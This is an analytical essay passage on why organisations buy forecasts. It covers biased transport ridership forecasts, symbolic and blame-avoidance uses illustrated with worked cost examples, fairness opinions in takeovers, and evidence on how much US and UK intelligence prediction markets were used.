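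Researchers have had to ask forecasters for evidence about their motives. TR News, a magazine about transport research, quotes an ethics article by the planning professor Martin Wachs, who interviewed consultants and wrote that consultants and planners had often "cooked" forecasts to win federal support for projects. The magazine also describes how a forecaster can raise the predicted number of passengers without changing the computer model, by assuming that downtown employment will jump or that car ownership will grow slowly. Interviews like these show that forecasts are cooked, but not how often.

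Brinkman (2003) interviewed 29 forecasters in the United States and Canada for *The Ethical Challenges and Professional Responses of Travel Demand Forecasters*. He concluded that those most likely to introduce bias assumed their work had little or no effect on policy. Some were disillusioned, while others were content because it spared them difficult ethical questions. Bias seemed to result from these attitudes rather than from simple corruption. Brinkman did not choose his interviewees at random, and a forecaster who has distorted a forecast has a motive to believe that nobody paid attention to it. But if he is right, an organisation that ignores its forecasts may end up with worse ones.

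A biased forecast may have a great deal of influence, though critics of transport planning tend to treat biased forecasts and unused forecasts as one problem. Suppose a railway would cost a city $100 million a year plus $1 per trip, and a bus network would cost $20 million a year plus $5 per trip. The railway is cheaper only if people make more than 20 million trips a year. If they will make 10 million, the railway will cost $110 million a year and the buses $70 million. But if the forecast is 106% too high, at 20.6 million trips, the railway appears slightly cheaper, at $120.6 million against $123 million. A council that believes the forecast will build the railway and spend $40 million a year more than it needed to.

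The forecaster in this example does not favour the railway directly, since the same inflated figure applies to both options. Brinkman argues that in transport studies generally, exaggerating demand for every option, as here, favours the ones with high fixed costs.

Now suppose the council has already promised the railway and would build it even if it expected 10 million trips. The forecast is just as inaccurate, but it hasn't affected the council's choice. A more accurate forecast would save the first council $40 million a year, but it wouldn't change the second council's decision, so the second council would be better off not paying for a forecast.

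A mayor who is certain to support a railway may still need federal money to build it, and a federal official may rely on the forecast to decide which city gets the money. The forecast that the mayor uses as a justification can therefore change the official's decision, and any bias in it does harm by influencing that decision. Voulgaris (2017) notes in *Crystal Balls and Black Boxes* that the US Federal Transit Administration had spent an average of more than $3 billion a year on new rail projects over the previous two decades.

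It is much harder to establish whether better forecasts would have changed those decisions. In *A Desire Named Streetcar*, Pickrell (1992) compared what planners expected with what happened on American transit projects, nearly all of them the largest public works their area had ever undertaken. He acknowledged in a related report that it is difficult to judge whether different forecasts would have led to different choices. Brinkman argues that forecasts probably matter, partly because planners around the world commission them even when no funding agency requires it. But this is weak evidence, since planners who only wanted to look competent would also commission them.

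### When a symbolic forecast is worth having

A forecast commissioned for show may still be useful, because publishing it can help to secure consent. Suppose each month of delay costs a company $400,000 in lost profit, and a respected forecast persuades local residents to drop an appeal that would have taken three months. The forecast is then worth $1.2 million to the company, even if no director reads it. This use is partly instrumental, because the forecast changes what the residents do.

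As with the bank's loan, the forecast has to affect the residents' decision. If they only wanted someone to listen to them, a public meeting would have been cheaper. The company should also ask whether the residents would still agree if they knew how the forecaster had reached the figure. If not, the company has gained its $1.2 million by misleading them, and some of that gain may come at their expense.

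A forecast can also expose an organisation's reasoning to challenge. Someone who asserts that a city needs a railway is hard to refute, but a forecaster who writes down an assumption of 5% annual growth in downtown jobs gives opponents something to check. Even a forecast commissioned to justify a decision can therefore be useful, perhaps against the buyer's wishes, but only if the forecaster publishes the assumptions while the decision is still open and someone outside has the time and skill to examine them. A 200-page report that omits its assumptions and appears a week before the vote may look open, but it gives opponents very little chance to challenge the reasoning.

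The best-supported reply is that forecasts made for show can build a capacity that an organisation uses later. Voulgaris interviewed 13 transit planning and forecasting professionals and analysed 67 completed American transit projects. The professionals recalled that forecasters first saw their job as promoting projects, later as making competition for federal money fair, and eventually as informing local decisions. Over the same period, forecasts of passengers and costs became steadily more accurate. The American Planning Association's *Uncovering JAPA*, which summarises her research, notes that between 1990 and 2003 competition for funds still gave forecasters a motive to overestimate ridership, but local transit agencies were beginning to use the forecasts in their own planning. Interviewees connected this with new forecasting software that applicants for federal money had to use.

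This partly answers Flyvbjerg and colleagues, who had found no improvement over 30 years, though they looked at older projects in many countries. It is less clear that the change of purpose improved the forecasts. Voulgaris also credits shorter construction times, which leave less time for circumstances to change, and the federal government was revising its rules throughout. The recollections of thirteen people are also thin evidence of what a whole profession thought it was doing. Still, her findings show that forecasts can become more useful even in a field where people first produced them to win grants.

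An organisation that claims a forecast built its capacity should be able to show what it kept. If a consultant delivers a report and takes the model away, the buyer has gained little capacity. Suppose a city pays $500,000 for a passenger model to support the case for a railway that it would have built anyway. Its own staff then use the model to improve bus routes, saving $200,000 a year, which covers the cost of the model in two and a half years. But if a $150,000 model would have been good enough for the bus routes, they justify only that much of the cost, and the city spent the other $350,000 on supporting the railway.

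### Signs that a reader can check

Few organisations will admit that they bought a forecast for show, and many won't realise they did. But outsiders can often examine the documents and dates they leave behind.

The easiest sign to check is whether the organisation ordered the forecast after committing itself to the project. A reader can compare the date of the forecaster's contract with the date the organisation bought the land, signed the main contract or made a public promise. Shank jokingly gives managers the rule "do it now and then gather data to prove you had the right idea". A late forecast can be innocent, because the organisation may still have to decide how large a station to build or when to open it. The forecaster's contract should then cover those questions. If it covers only whether the railway is needed, the organisation probably wants a justification.

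The terms of reference, which set out what the forecaster must do, may also fix the answer. They might require her to "demonstrate the need" for a project, compare it only with doing nothing, or use the client's own optimistic figure for population growth. Voulgaris retells a joke in which a job interviewer asks three applicants to add up some numbers. The accountant gives the exact total, the engineer gives an estimate, and the travel forecaster asks what the interviewer would like them to add up to. Negrete (2011), in *Is There A Problem of Ethics in Transit Consulting?*, quotes the consultant Jarrett Walker, who thinks reputable consultants should refuse work that involves "declaring that night is day" to cover up a bad political decision. A client can have good reasons to specify an assumption, as when a ministry wants every city to use the same population figures to make their proposals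 comparable. A client has less reason to forbid the forecaster to show what happens if the assumption is wrong.

Another sign is that nobody can name the person who will use the forecast. Langley's article for managers mentions earlier research finding that public bodies often ignore evaluations because no identifiable sponsor needs them. "Senior leadership" or "stakeholders" is too vague an answer, because nobody can ask such a group what it would do after each result. A public weather forecast has no single user either, but its publisher can describe the farmers and sailors who rely on it and the choices they face. A forecast with no named user and no describable group of users is more likely to be meant to provide legitimacy than to justify a decision, since a person defending a decision usually knows whom they need to convince.

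Legitimacy is also the more likely motive when an organisation publishes a forecast without discussing it internally. There may be a launch event, a foreword by the chief executive and a press release, but no mention of the results in the minutes of the next three board meetings. Minutes are incomplete, though, and directors may have discussed a draft informally, so establishing whether they used it takes more careful methods. When the motive is to justify a decision, staff may discuss the forecast at length, but mostly how to present it, and successive drafts may move towards the figure that the project needs. For example, a railway might need a forecast of 20 million trips to qualify for a grant. If the first draft predicts 12 million and the final version predicts 20.5 million, a reader should ask which assumptions changed and who asked for the changes.

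## Forecasts commissioned as protection against blame

A forecast of 20 million trips benefits the whole railway if the railway needs that figure to win a grant. Other forecasts mostly benefit the person who orders them. If a project fails, an expert's report dated before the decision will help the responsible manager explain himself. This is a form of blame avoidance, which means making or documenting decisions to limit one's own liability if things go badly, even if this harms the organisation.

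### What a forecast on file is worth to the manager

Suppose one manager is responsible for the plant, and his superiors will blame him if demand is low, which has a 40% chance. If demand is low and he has no forecast on file, he will lose a promotion worth $100,000 to him. If he can show that he consulted an expert, the promotion will only be delayed, at a cost to him of $40,000. Assume for now that nobody checks what the forecast said. Having a forecast then saves him $60,000 when demand is low, or $24,000 on average.

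The forecaster who is right 70% of the time can't improve this decision, because the company should build whatever she predicts. The manager would still gain by paying her anything up to $24,000 of his own money. In general, he will buy a forecast that won't change his choice if it costs him less than

q × (U − D)

where q is the probability of a bad outcome, U is his penalty for an undocumented decision that goes wrong, and D is his penalty for a documented one. The forecaster's accuracy doesn't appear in the formula.

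If she charges $50,000, he won't hire her with his own money, but he will with the company's. Many managers are between these two cases, because the fee comes out of a budget they would like to spend on other things. If each dollar of that budget is worth ten cents to him, he will accept any fee below $240,000. The company gets no better decision, so the whole fee is excess demand.

The forecast does benefit the company if the manager would otherwise be too frightened to build. Suppose he earns a $50,000 bonus if the plant succeeds, which is worth $30,000 to him on average. Without a forecast, his expected penalty is $40,000, so he would rather drop the plan. With a forecast on file, his expected penalty falls to $16,000, so he goes ahead, and the company has spent $50,000 on the forecast to get a plant worth $14 million on average. But the company sets the penalty, so it could have had the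 plant without the forecast by promising him a penalty of less than $75,000 if the plant failed.

### Why clients pay for poor forecasts

The forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong thought that this motive might explain why people keep paying for expert forecasts that are no more accurate than those of people with modest expertise. *The Seer-Sucker Theory* (Armstrong, 1980) reviewed studies from finance, psychology, medicine and other fields, and concluded that expertise beyond a modest level does almost nothing to improve the accuracy of forecasts of change. In one of the studies, a *Wall Street Journal* editor with a reputation for successful forecasts predicted 90 changes in the stock market between 1902 and 1929 and got 45 of them right. Armstrong advised clients to hire the cheapest expert, and concluded that "suckers will pay for the existence of seers" however much evidence there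 is against seers.

He suggested that clients might keep paying because they want to avoid responsibility and don't much care about accuracy. If they call in the best expert available, they escape blame when the forecast is wrong. His example was the New York courts, which asked psychiatrists to predict whether mental patients were dangerous. Numerous studies had found that psychiatrists couldn't predict this, yet 87% of the courts in one study accepted their diagnosis. A judge who frees a patient against medical advice will be in serious trouble if the patient attacks someone, while a judge who confines a harmless patient may never hear of the mistake. But judges who simply believed the psychiatrists would also have accepted the diagnosis, so the 87% figure doesn't show that they were avoiding blame.

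Armstrong also describes six Michigan hospitals that commissioned long-range forecasts of how many beds they would need. The administrators were satisfied with forecasts that matched what they already believed and ignored the rest. The hospitals ended up with 50% too many beds. This example fits his theory badly. In five of the six hospitals, the experts had predicted a lower figure than the administrators, so following the experts would probably have helped. The administrators also lost their protection against blame, since the file now held an expert forecast that contradicted their decision. They seem more like the mayor who wants support for a tram line.

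Armstrong's evidence shows that a little expertise did help, so it doesn't imply that all forecasts are worthless. In one study, psychologists with doctorates and trainees were equally good at predicting how clients would answer personality tests, and both groups did better than undergraduates. The evidence counts mainly against paying extra for a famous expert, which is the decision that a wish for protection from blame would influence most.

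Political scientists have described the same motive in government. In *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986), Kent Weaver argued that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. In *The Blame Game* (2011), Christopher Hood grouped officials' methods into changing how people see an event, handing responsibility to someone else, and choosing policies or procedures that expose them to less blame. A forecast can help with all three. A minister can quote it to journalists or say that the judgement was the forecaster's. She can also require a forecast for every large project so that no official has to answer for relying on one, which means officials must order forecasts even when they have no use for them.

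### How often managers decide defensively

A manager makes a defensive decision when he chooses an option he thinks is second best for the organisation because it protects him. In *C. Y. A*, Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year had a defensive component. The average was 2.5. Four in five managers reported at least one, and 17% said at least half of their decisions were defensive.

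Managers passed the invitation down through six levels of the hierarchy, so between about 1,500 and 2,700 of the organisation's 20,000 managers probably received it. Artinger and colleagues think the true rate is higher, because people tend to under-report such decisions, even anonymously. But managers with grievances may have been more willing to answer, and a decision can have a "defensive component" without being the second-best choice.

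The survey is also only indirect evidence about forecasts. Artinger and colleagues begin with managers who hire consultants to take the blame for decisions already made, but they didn't measure how common this is. Of the defensive decisions that managers gave as examples, 35% were about avoiding conflict and 19% about giving in to superiors. Few managers mentioned fear of legal consequences. One manager had kept a senior colleague whom he thought harmful to the team, and a forecast would not have made it easier to tell that colleague to leave.

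About half of those who suggested a remedy wanted more information or resources, although a lack of either explained only about a fifth of the examples. A manager who fears blame may sincerely believe that he needs another report.

Defensive medicine is a closer parallel to buying forecasts. Artinger and colleagues cite a study in which 93% of American doctors practised it, for example by ordering scans that patients didn't need. The patient or an insurer pays for such a scan, and the doctor can show it in court.

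If the penalty model is right, managers should decide less defensively when they expect less punishment. In the German survey, teams that tried to learn from failures instead of looking for a culprit reported fewer defensive decisions, but the correlation was modest (−0.31) and can't show which caused which. *Coping with uncertainty* (2025) reports an experiment in which 315 managers at a large organisation responded to invented scenarios. They made more defensive decisions when people in the scenario did not feel safe taking risks, unless the leader was authentic. The article also estimates that defensive decisions cost the organisation opportunities worth 10.8% of its annual revenue. This is a first estimate for one organisation, and it covers every kind of defensive decision.

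### Fairness opinions in company takeovers

When one company offers to buy another, the directors of either can pay an outside firm, usually an investment bank, for a fairness opinion, a judgement on whether the price is fair. The bank normally supports its opinion with a valuation based on forecasts of the target company's earnings. Many boards have bought these opinions partly for legal protection, so they are a good test of whether advice bought for protection also improves decisions.

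*Smith v. Van Gorkom*, decided by the Supreme Court of Delaware in 1985, concerned the sale of Trans Union, a railcar leasing company. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, had suggested a price of $55 a share to a buyer when the shares were trading at about $38. He chose the figure by working out whether a buyer could borrow the money and repay it largely from Trans Union's own cash, without calculating what the company was worth. The directors approved the sale at a two-hour meeting after hearing him speak for 20 minutes. They had not seen a written summary of the terms. The court found them grossly negligent.

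The judges said they were not making fairness opinions or outside valuations a legal requirement. They noted that a company's own staff may be better placed to value it, and that the law protects directors who rely on staff reports in good faith. Trans Union's finance chief was at the meeting and had studied what price a buyer could finance. Nobody asked to see his study, and the court said a few questions would have revealed that it wasn't a valuation.

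Even so, boards began buying more fairness opinions. Cleveland, in *An Economic and Behavioral Analysis of Investment Bankers When Delivering Fairness Opinions*, explains that the court had suggested an opinion would protect directors from liability. Shaffer (2019), in *Truth and Bias in M&A Target Fairness Valuations*, says people have since regarded an opinion as effectively mandatory for the target's directors.

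The legal danger later shrank. According to Open Casebook's *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, Delaware soon allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for carelessness, nearly all companies did so, and a court would be unlikely to impose liability on the same facts today. Yet demand for the opinions remained high. The penalty model can explain this. The company pays the bank, so a director gains from an opinion even if it reduces her risk only slightly, and a lawsuit can take up her time and damage her reputation even when it costs her no money. Boards may also want an opinion for legitimacy, as hospitals may want a forecast.

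Studies disagree about whether the opinions improve deals. Kisgen, Qian and Song (2009), in *Are fairness opinions fair?*, studied takeovers from 1994 to 2003, in which 80% of targets and 37% of acquirers bought an opinion. The targets' opinions had no effect on deal outcomes. Acquirers with an opinion paid a lower premium over the market price, but their returns when the deal was announced were 2.3% lower, which Kisgen and colleagues interpret as investor scepticism. Liu (2018), in *The Wealth Effects of Fairness Opinions in Takeovers*, found no such harm to acquirers' shareholders, and a benefit after Rule 2290 made banks disclose their conflicts of interest.

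Deals with and without fairness opinions are difficult to compare because boards choose whether to buy an opinion. The Middle Market's *Regarding Fairness Opinions, Pros Ask What's Fair* describes unfinished research on 1,927 deals from 1980 to 2004, in which targets received an average premium of 48% when a bank had given an opinion and 54% when none had. The opinions may have helped directors accept worse offers. But directors may also have bought them because the offers were low and shareholders were more likely to sue.

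The valuations do contain information. Shaffer studied valuations of target companies from 2006 to 2016. Once a takeover is complete, nobody can observe how the target would have done alone, so he examined a small group of deals that collapsed unexpectedly after the valuations became public. The targets with higher valuations later earned higher returns, even after he allowed for the premium their shareholders had lost. Cain found in *The information content of fairness opinions in negotiated mergers* that, between 1998 and 2005, banks working for targets valued them correctly on average, while banks working for acquirers valued them well above the offer price.

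But Shaffer also found that banks adjusted their valuations to suit the agreed price, which they were supposed to be checking. They did this through the discount rate, which determines how much less a dollar of future earnings is worth than a dollar today. When the agreed premium was 5 percentage points lower, banks used a discount rate about 0.1 points higher on average, enough to lower a typical valuation by about 1.5 points of premium, or 30% of the difference. This bias shrank in later years, probably because a Delaware court had criticised one such valuation.

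An opinion can contain real information and still not change the target's decision. The directors may have settled on the sale before the bank reports, and the bank may have little reason to object. Australian experts do object, and their objections can affect the price. *The Role of Independent Expert Reports in Australian M&A Market* covers 2,888 deals between 1991 and 2013 and finds that when an expert called an offer "neither fair nor reasonable", the buyer raised the premium by 5%. In those cases the report was worth money to the target's shareholders, whether or not it helped the directors.

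Davidoff (2006), in *Fairness Opinions*, recommends that Delaware's courts stop implicitly requiring a fairness opinion when the market has set the price. In other cases, he recommends that they treat an opinion as only one sign of whether directors took care. In the penalty model, these changes would reduce the gap between U and D, giving directors who expect to learn nothing from an opinion less reason to buy one.

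### Does having to answer for a decision improve it?

Expecting to explain a decision may make people think harder about it, which is a good reason to ask managers for documents. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, in which people answer for how they reached a judgement, from outcome accountability, in which they answer for whether it was right. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes how experimental research has emphasised the benefits of process accountability. But most of these experiments were single laboratory sessions.

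Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared the two kinds of accountability over ten months in a tournament with 1,850 forecasters and 137 questions about world events. One question might ask whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. They randomly assigned the forecasters to answer for their accuracy, for the quality of their reasoning, or equally for both. They measured accuracy by the Brier score, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 2. A forecaster who always answers 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5.

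| What forecasters answered for | Brier score of the group's average forecast |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.28 |
| Accuracy and reasoning | 0.30 |
| Reasoning | 0.33 |

A separate group that was not held accountable for anything scored 0.41. This suggests that any accountability helps, but Chang and colleagues warn that this group was not well matched with the others. People held accountable for their reasoning also wrote explanations that did more to improve other people's forecasts. An organisation whose staff learn from one another's reports might accept slightly less accurate forecasts in exchange for more useful explanations.

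Part of the process score counted visible activity, such as the links a forecaster cited and the news stories they opened. In earlier years, forecasters who did more of this had been more accurate, and the forecasters being scored knew only roughly how the scoring worked. A manager who knows that an auditor will look for an expert report has a much easier target than they did. Chang and colleagues observe that following standard practice is politically prudent, because people can say afterwards that they did all they could.

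In the three experiments in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), process accountability improved judgement in fairly simple tasks but not in more complex ones. People who must answer to others may also look for information that those others will like. In a simulated meeting with real staff from several advertising agencies, described in *Do the Right Thing*, accountability sometimes led managers to stress what the people they answered to would accept over what was most accurate.

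### When a forecast makes the blame worse

So far, nobody in the penalty model checks what the forecaster predicted. Suppose instead that the manager's superiors do. If the plant fails after she predicted "low", they accuse him of ignoring a warning and he loses his job, which costs him $200,000. If it fails after she predicted "high", he still loses only $40,000. Nobody punishes him for not building.

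Out of 100 cases, the 70% forecaster correctly predicts "low" in 28 and wrongly predicts "high" in 12. The manager's expected penalty then depends on what he does with her forecast:

| What the manager does | His expected penalty | Company's average profit, before the fee |
|---|---|---|
| Builds without a forecast | $40,000 | $14 million |
| Orders a forecast and always builds | $60,800 | $14 million |
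| Orders a forecast and builds only after "high" | $4,800 | $11.4 million |

The manager is safest from blame if he orders the forecast and follows it, although the company then earns less. A forecast that would otherwise be useless therefore harms the company, because he would risk blame by ignoring it.

If the board has already committed the company to building, the manager can't act on a forecast of "low". He is then safer without the forecast, as he would be with any penalty above about $126,000 for ignoring a warning. Fear of blame can therefore lead one manager to order a useless forecast and another to avoid a useful one. The forecaster who is right 90% of the time would put a manager who has to build at even greater risk of blame, because more of the failures would follow a warning.

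Avoidance of forecasts is hard to study because researchers would have to count forecasts that officials decided not to commission, and the evidence is mostly indirect. Artinger and colleagues suspect that some superiors didn't pass on their survey because they feared what their subordinates would report. *Defensive Administration*, by Battini and Decarolis, is about public officials who do nothing, or choose something else, because they fear that a useful decision will harm them personally. *Bureaucratic incapacity in transition democracies*, Hajnal's 2005 draft study of Hungarian ministries, describes managers who push decisions up to their superiors. An official who has passed a decision up no longer needs a forecast for it. But neither Hajnal's study nor *Defensive Administration* isolates the fear of having ignored a forecast.

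Courts can make ignorance a poor defence. In *Van Gorkom*, the Supreme Court of Delaware judged the directors by whether they had informed themselves of all important information reasonably available to them. Under that standard, a director gains little by leaving a study unread. But a heavier penalty for not asking also makes any report more valuable to her as protection, including one that could never have changed her vote.

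### Signs that the buyer wants protection

A manager who wants protection against blame will order more forecasts when he has more to lose personally, whereas one who wants help with the decision will order more when he is unsure which option is best. An auditor can compare the forecasts one manager ordered for different projects. If he ordered three for a nearly certain project that the chief executive was watching, and none for a doubtful one that nobody had noticed, he probably wanted protection.

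Takeovers show a similar pattern. Kisgen and colleagues found that targets bought fairness opinions more than twice as often as acquirers did, even though in a cash deal the target's shareholders know exactly what they will receive, while the buyer has to guess what the target will earn for years to come. Acquirers may have valued the target themselves and felt no need for a formal opinion. The finality of a sale for the seller may also explain part of the gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the targets' directors were protecting themselves.

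Another sign is that the buyer prefers a reputable forecaster to an accurate one. Suppose the manager has already decided to build, and nobody will check what the forecast said. A famous forecaster who is right 70% of the time saves him $24,000 on average. An unknown one who is right 90% of the time may save him only $8,000, because his superiors have never heard of her and her forecast reduces his penalty only from $100,000 to $80,000. He will hire the famous one, although the unknown forecaster's work would be worth $1.8 million to the company if he were willing to act on it. Reputation can be a sensible guide when forecasters have no track records to compare, but relying on it is more suspicious when the records exist and the buyer never asked for them.

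The buyer may also accept a vague result. If the forecaster writes that "demand could weaken under some scenarios", the manager can show that he consulted an expert, and nobody can later accuse him of building despite a clear "low". The vagueness also protects the forecaster, since no level of demand would prove her wrong. A bank can protect a board in the same way by giving a range of fair prices wide enough to include the offer. Ohta models the width of these ranges in *The Fairness Opinion Puzzle* and concludes that it depends partly on the board's private incentives.

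Honest forecasters often give wide ranges too, because the future is uncertain. But they can say how likely the result is to fall inside the range, and a reader can check that probability against the results of many forecasts. If a forecaster gives an 80% range for demand at each of 20 plants, demand should fall inside the range at about 16 of them. A manager needs the probability to use the range, since he can't compare "could weaken" with a threshold of 25%.

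## How to find out whether a forecast was used

To find out whether a forecast affected a decision, an evaluator has to look at what people did with it, because neither the buyer's motive nor the forecaster's accuracy shows this.

### Three ways of using a forecast

The American sociologist Carol Weiss, who studied how governments use social research, distinguished several kinds of use, three of which apply well to forecasts. A forecast can change a decision. It can change how people think about a problem, perhaps long before they have anything to decide. Or people who have already made up their minds can use it to support their position, which Boswell calls the substantiating use.

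If the 90% forecaster predicts "low" and the board cancels the plant, her forecast has changed a decision. If the directors build anyway, but realise from her report how much they depend on three large customers, it has changed how they think, and they may sign up customers earlier for their next plant. If she predicts "high" and a sales director who always wanted the plant quotes her to his opponents, he is using her forecast to support a view he already held.

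Weiss thought that research most often reaches policy by gradually changing how people think. She didn't object to using research as ammunition, as long as all sides could see the findings and nobody distorted them. Ammunition can also change a decision if the sales director's forecast wins over opponents who were undecided.

The easiest way to claim that a forecast was used is to say that it changed people's thinking. This kind of use is also the hardest to check, because a claim like "it shaped the debate" is compatible with almost anything that happens later. An evaluator can check the claim only if someone names the belief that changed, who held it, and a later choice that depended on it.

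### Five methods, from strongest to weakest

The best evidence of whether a forecast was used in a particular decision is a rule that somebody recorded before seeing the forecast, such as the purchasing manager's statement that he would sign the ten-year contract unless the chance of high demand fell below 50%. If the forecast puts that chance at 39% and he buys month by month, an evaluator knows what he would have done without the forecast and what changed his mind. If he signs anyway, the evaluator knows that he ignored the forecast.

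If the forecast is 78%, he signs, as he would have without it. But he used the forecast, because he would have acted differently if the result had been different. The 90% forecaster predicts "high" in 58 cases out of 100, and in all of them the board builds, as it would have without her. An evaluator who looked at only one of those cases might conclude that a forecast worth $1.8 million had been useless. Recording the rule prevents this mistake, although it doesn't show that the rule was sensible.

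When nobody has recorded a rule, the evaluator can ask people to write down their choice and their confidence just before they open the report and again just after. If the two notes are only an hour apart, little else is likely to have changed their minds. If every director's estimate falls from 60% to 39% and they all still vote to build, the forecast has changed their beliefs but not their decision. However, people may be reluctant to change a vote they have just written down, and the real vote may take place months later, after other news. The notes also can't show whether a change was an improvement, as with the students who turned down a course after waiting to hear who would teach it.

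Another approach is to compare units that received forecasts with similar units that didn't. A bank could give forecasts of local house prices to half of its branches, chosen at random, and compare their lending with that of the others. This is the best way to measure the average effect of a forecast, including any effect staff don't notice, but it doesn't show whether the forecast changed any particular loan. Most available comparisons aren't random. Hospitals that buy forecasts, for example, may be better run or richer than those that don't.

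Such comparisons also need many decisions. If branches without forecasts refuse 20% of loans and branches with forecasts refuse 30%, an evaluator would need roughly 300 loans in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A ministry that approves two railways a decade makes too few decisions for this. Comparing totals can also miss changes that cancel out. If forecasts turn ten approvals into refusals and ten refusals into approvals, twenty decisions have changed but the number of approvals hasn't, so the evaluator should also check how the loans turned out.

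An evaluator who arrives after the decision has to rely on documents and interviews. Suppose a draft paper recommends the big plant, the forecast arrives on 3 May, and a draft dated 10 May recommends the small plant and quotes the forecast. This is fairly good evidence that the forecast was used, particularly if the people involved separately describe the same sequence of events. It is weaker if the finance director also asked for a cheaper option that week. Documents can show that a forecast reached the right people in time, but they rarely show what those people would have done without it. Officials may also have written the documents partly to defend the decision.

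Citation counts are easy to collect, but they are the weakest evidence. They show that somebody knew of a forecast and wanted to mention it, perhaps without reading it, and perhaps to support an argument or to disagree. A very low count can be more informative than a high one. If a forecasting unit exists only to supply figures for ministers' briefings and the briefings never mention it, the unit is probably not doing its job.

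### Why users' own reports mislead

People who received a forecast may not know whether it helped, so the obvious method of asking them can be misleading. Someone who has waited three months for a forecast tends to assume that she needed it. She may also misremember her earlier view as closer to the forecast than it was, or further from it.

People also have reasons to distort their answers. The manager who approved the fee will want the forecast to have been useful. A minister may want to appear open to evidence, or may not want to admit that an outsider changed her mind. Interviews can therefore overstate or understate a forecast's influence, and doing more of them won't necessarily cancel out the errors.

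The wording of the question also matters. Suppose 15 of 20 managers say that a forecast "informed" their decision, but the notes they wrote before and after reading it show that only two changed their choice. All 15 may be telling the truth, since someone who reads a forecast with interest has been informed by it. A better question is, "What would you have done if the forecast had never arrived?" The answer is still a guess, but it is a guess about whether the forecast changed the decision.

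### The US intelligence agencies' prediction market

Judgemental forecasting, in which people estimate probabilities by judgement instead of with a statistical model, is a good field for these methods. Governments and charities have spent heavily on it, and researchers have measured its accuracy much more carefully than its use.

In 2010 the US intelligence agencies opened a prediction market on their classified network. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract paying $1 for a North Korean nuclear test by a certain date trades at 60 cents, the traders think the chance is about 60%. This market used points instead of money to avoid conflicts of interest. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) reports that about 4,300 people made an estimated 190,000 forecasts on it,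 and that these proved more accurate than the predictions in ordinary intelligence reports.

One interviewee estimated that finished intelligence reports cited the market only 10 to 20 times in its lifetime. That is one or two citations a year, or one for every 9,500 to 19,000 forecasts. This is only one person's estimate, and analysts could have looked at the market without citing it. But the agencies' reports were the obvious way for the market's forecasts to reach decision-makers, so the low count is fairly strong evidence that few forecasts reached them.

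The market closed because no agency wanted to keep running it. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the agencies' joint assessments, ran it for a time, then handed it back to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research agency that had helped set it up. IARPA's leaders decided operating a finished system was not their job, and the funding ran out in 2020.

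From 2010 to 2015 IARPA also funded a competition to find the best way to combine prediction polls, in which people state probabilities without trading. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, was more accurate than the market. The agencies circulated the project's training course to analysts, and the course may have changed how some of them think. But none of the people Samotin and colleagues interviewed knew of any attempt to include prediction poll results in a finished report.

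The researchers interviewed 25 national security professionals and sorted the obstacles they described into five groups:

| Obstacle | Interviewees who raised it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic politics | 60% | No office was responsible for getting the forecasts into reports |
| Lack of interest | 56% | The forecasts seemed interesting but not immediately relevant |
| Doubts about the tools' value | 48% | An analyst thought the market was for bored colleagues |
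| Difficulty of use | 8% | An analyst had no time to try it |
| Lack of transparency | 8% | Without seeing the method, people tended to discount the result |

These percentages are less exact than they look. They come mainly from answers to a question about how to help new forecasting projects survive beyond the research stage. The three researchers counted an answer towards an obstacle if any one of them thought it was related. The researchers also found many interviewees through earlier forecasting projects, and people who like forecasting may prefer to blame the market's failure on bureaucracy rather than on the forecasts.

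One interviewee argued that most high-stakes choices in foreign policy don't depend on whether the chance of something is 20% or 40%, because the decision threshold is usually outside that range. If she is right, neither a more accurate market nor a more efficient bureaucracy would have helped with those choices. Nobody seems to have checked this by going through actual decisions one at a time.

Another interviewee thought that a few stories of forecasts affecting senior officials' decisions would persuade analysts more than any rigorous study of accuracy. This suggests that such stories were scarce after a decade, and the interviewees were better placed than outsiders to have heard them. But Samotin and colleagues studied why the agencies didn't adopt the forecasts, and did not measure how the forecasts affected decisions. Their evidence shows that the market had little influence on reports,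 though it can't rule out that a few officials consulted the market at an important moment.

Most interviewees (60%) supported requiring analysts to mention crowd forecasts and explain any disagreement with them. Others feared that analysts would treat this as a formality. Such a requirement might improve some reports, but it would make citation counts useless as a measure of forecast use, since every report would cite the forecasts whether or not anybody had thought about them.

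### Cosmic Bazaar and later programmes

The British government launched its own platform, Cosmic Bazaar, in April 2020, as a forecasting tournament and not strictly a market. According to The Economist's *How spooks are turning to superforecasting in the Cosmic Bazaar* (2021), civil servants, diplomats, police officers and spies used it to forecast, for example, whether China would invade Taiwan by a particular date. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who oversees standards of analysis across the British intelligence community, ran the programme. It had 2,000 forecasters by February 2023, when INFER (2023), a platform that supported the US government, announced that the two platforms would compare their forecasts on the same questions.

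In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) published a notice seeking a supplier of crowd-forecasting software for "high priority questions related to analysis and assessment". The notice was an early enquiry to suppliers and didn't commit the government to buying anything. The executive director of the Swift Centre, a British forecasting organisation that advises government teams, has since written that the UK closed its internal forecasting market. He is well placed to know, but the government does not appear to have confirmed the closure. No published study appears to have examined whether Cosmic Bazaar changed a decision.

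The forecasting platform INFER became part of RAND, an American research organisation, in 2024. RAND (2024) reports 32,565 forecasts on 124 questions in its review of that year's impact, a measure of how active the forecasters were. Most of its examples of influence are plans. One team says that its results "will help inform proposed policy actions", and another intends to use the forecasts in future commentaries. RAND had relaunched the platform only three months earlier, so it could hardly have reported much more. But these plans are even weaker evidence of use than ordinary users' reports, because the use had not happened yet. An evaluator could now ask both teams which proposals would have been different without the forecasts.

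The Federation of American Scientists' *Collaborative Intelligence* proposes a new forecasting programme for the US intelligence agencies. The programme would work with government departments to choose the questions and put the answers into their existing briefings, which addresses two of the main obstacles that Samotin and colleagues found. It would work better if each department also had to write down which answer would change its plans when it chose a question.

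### The dispute over charitable funding

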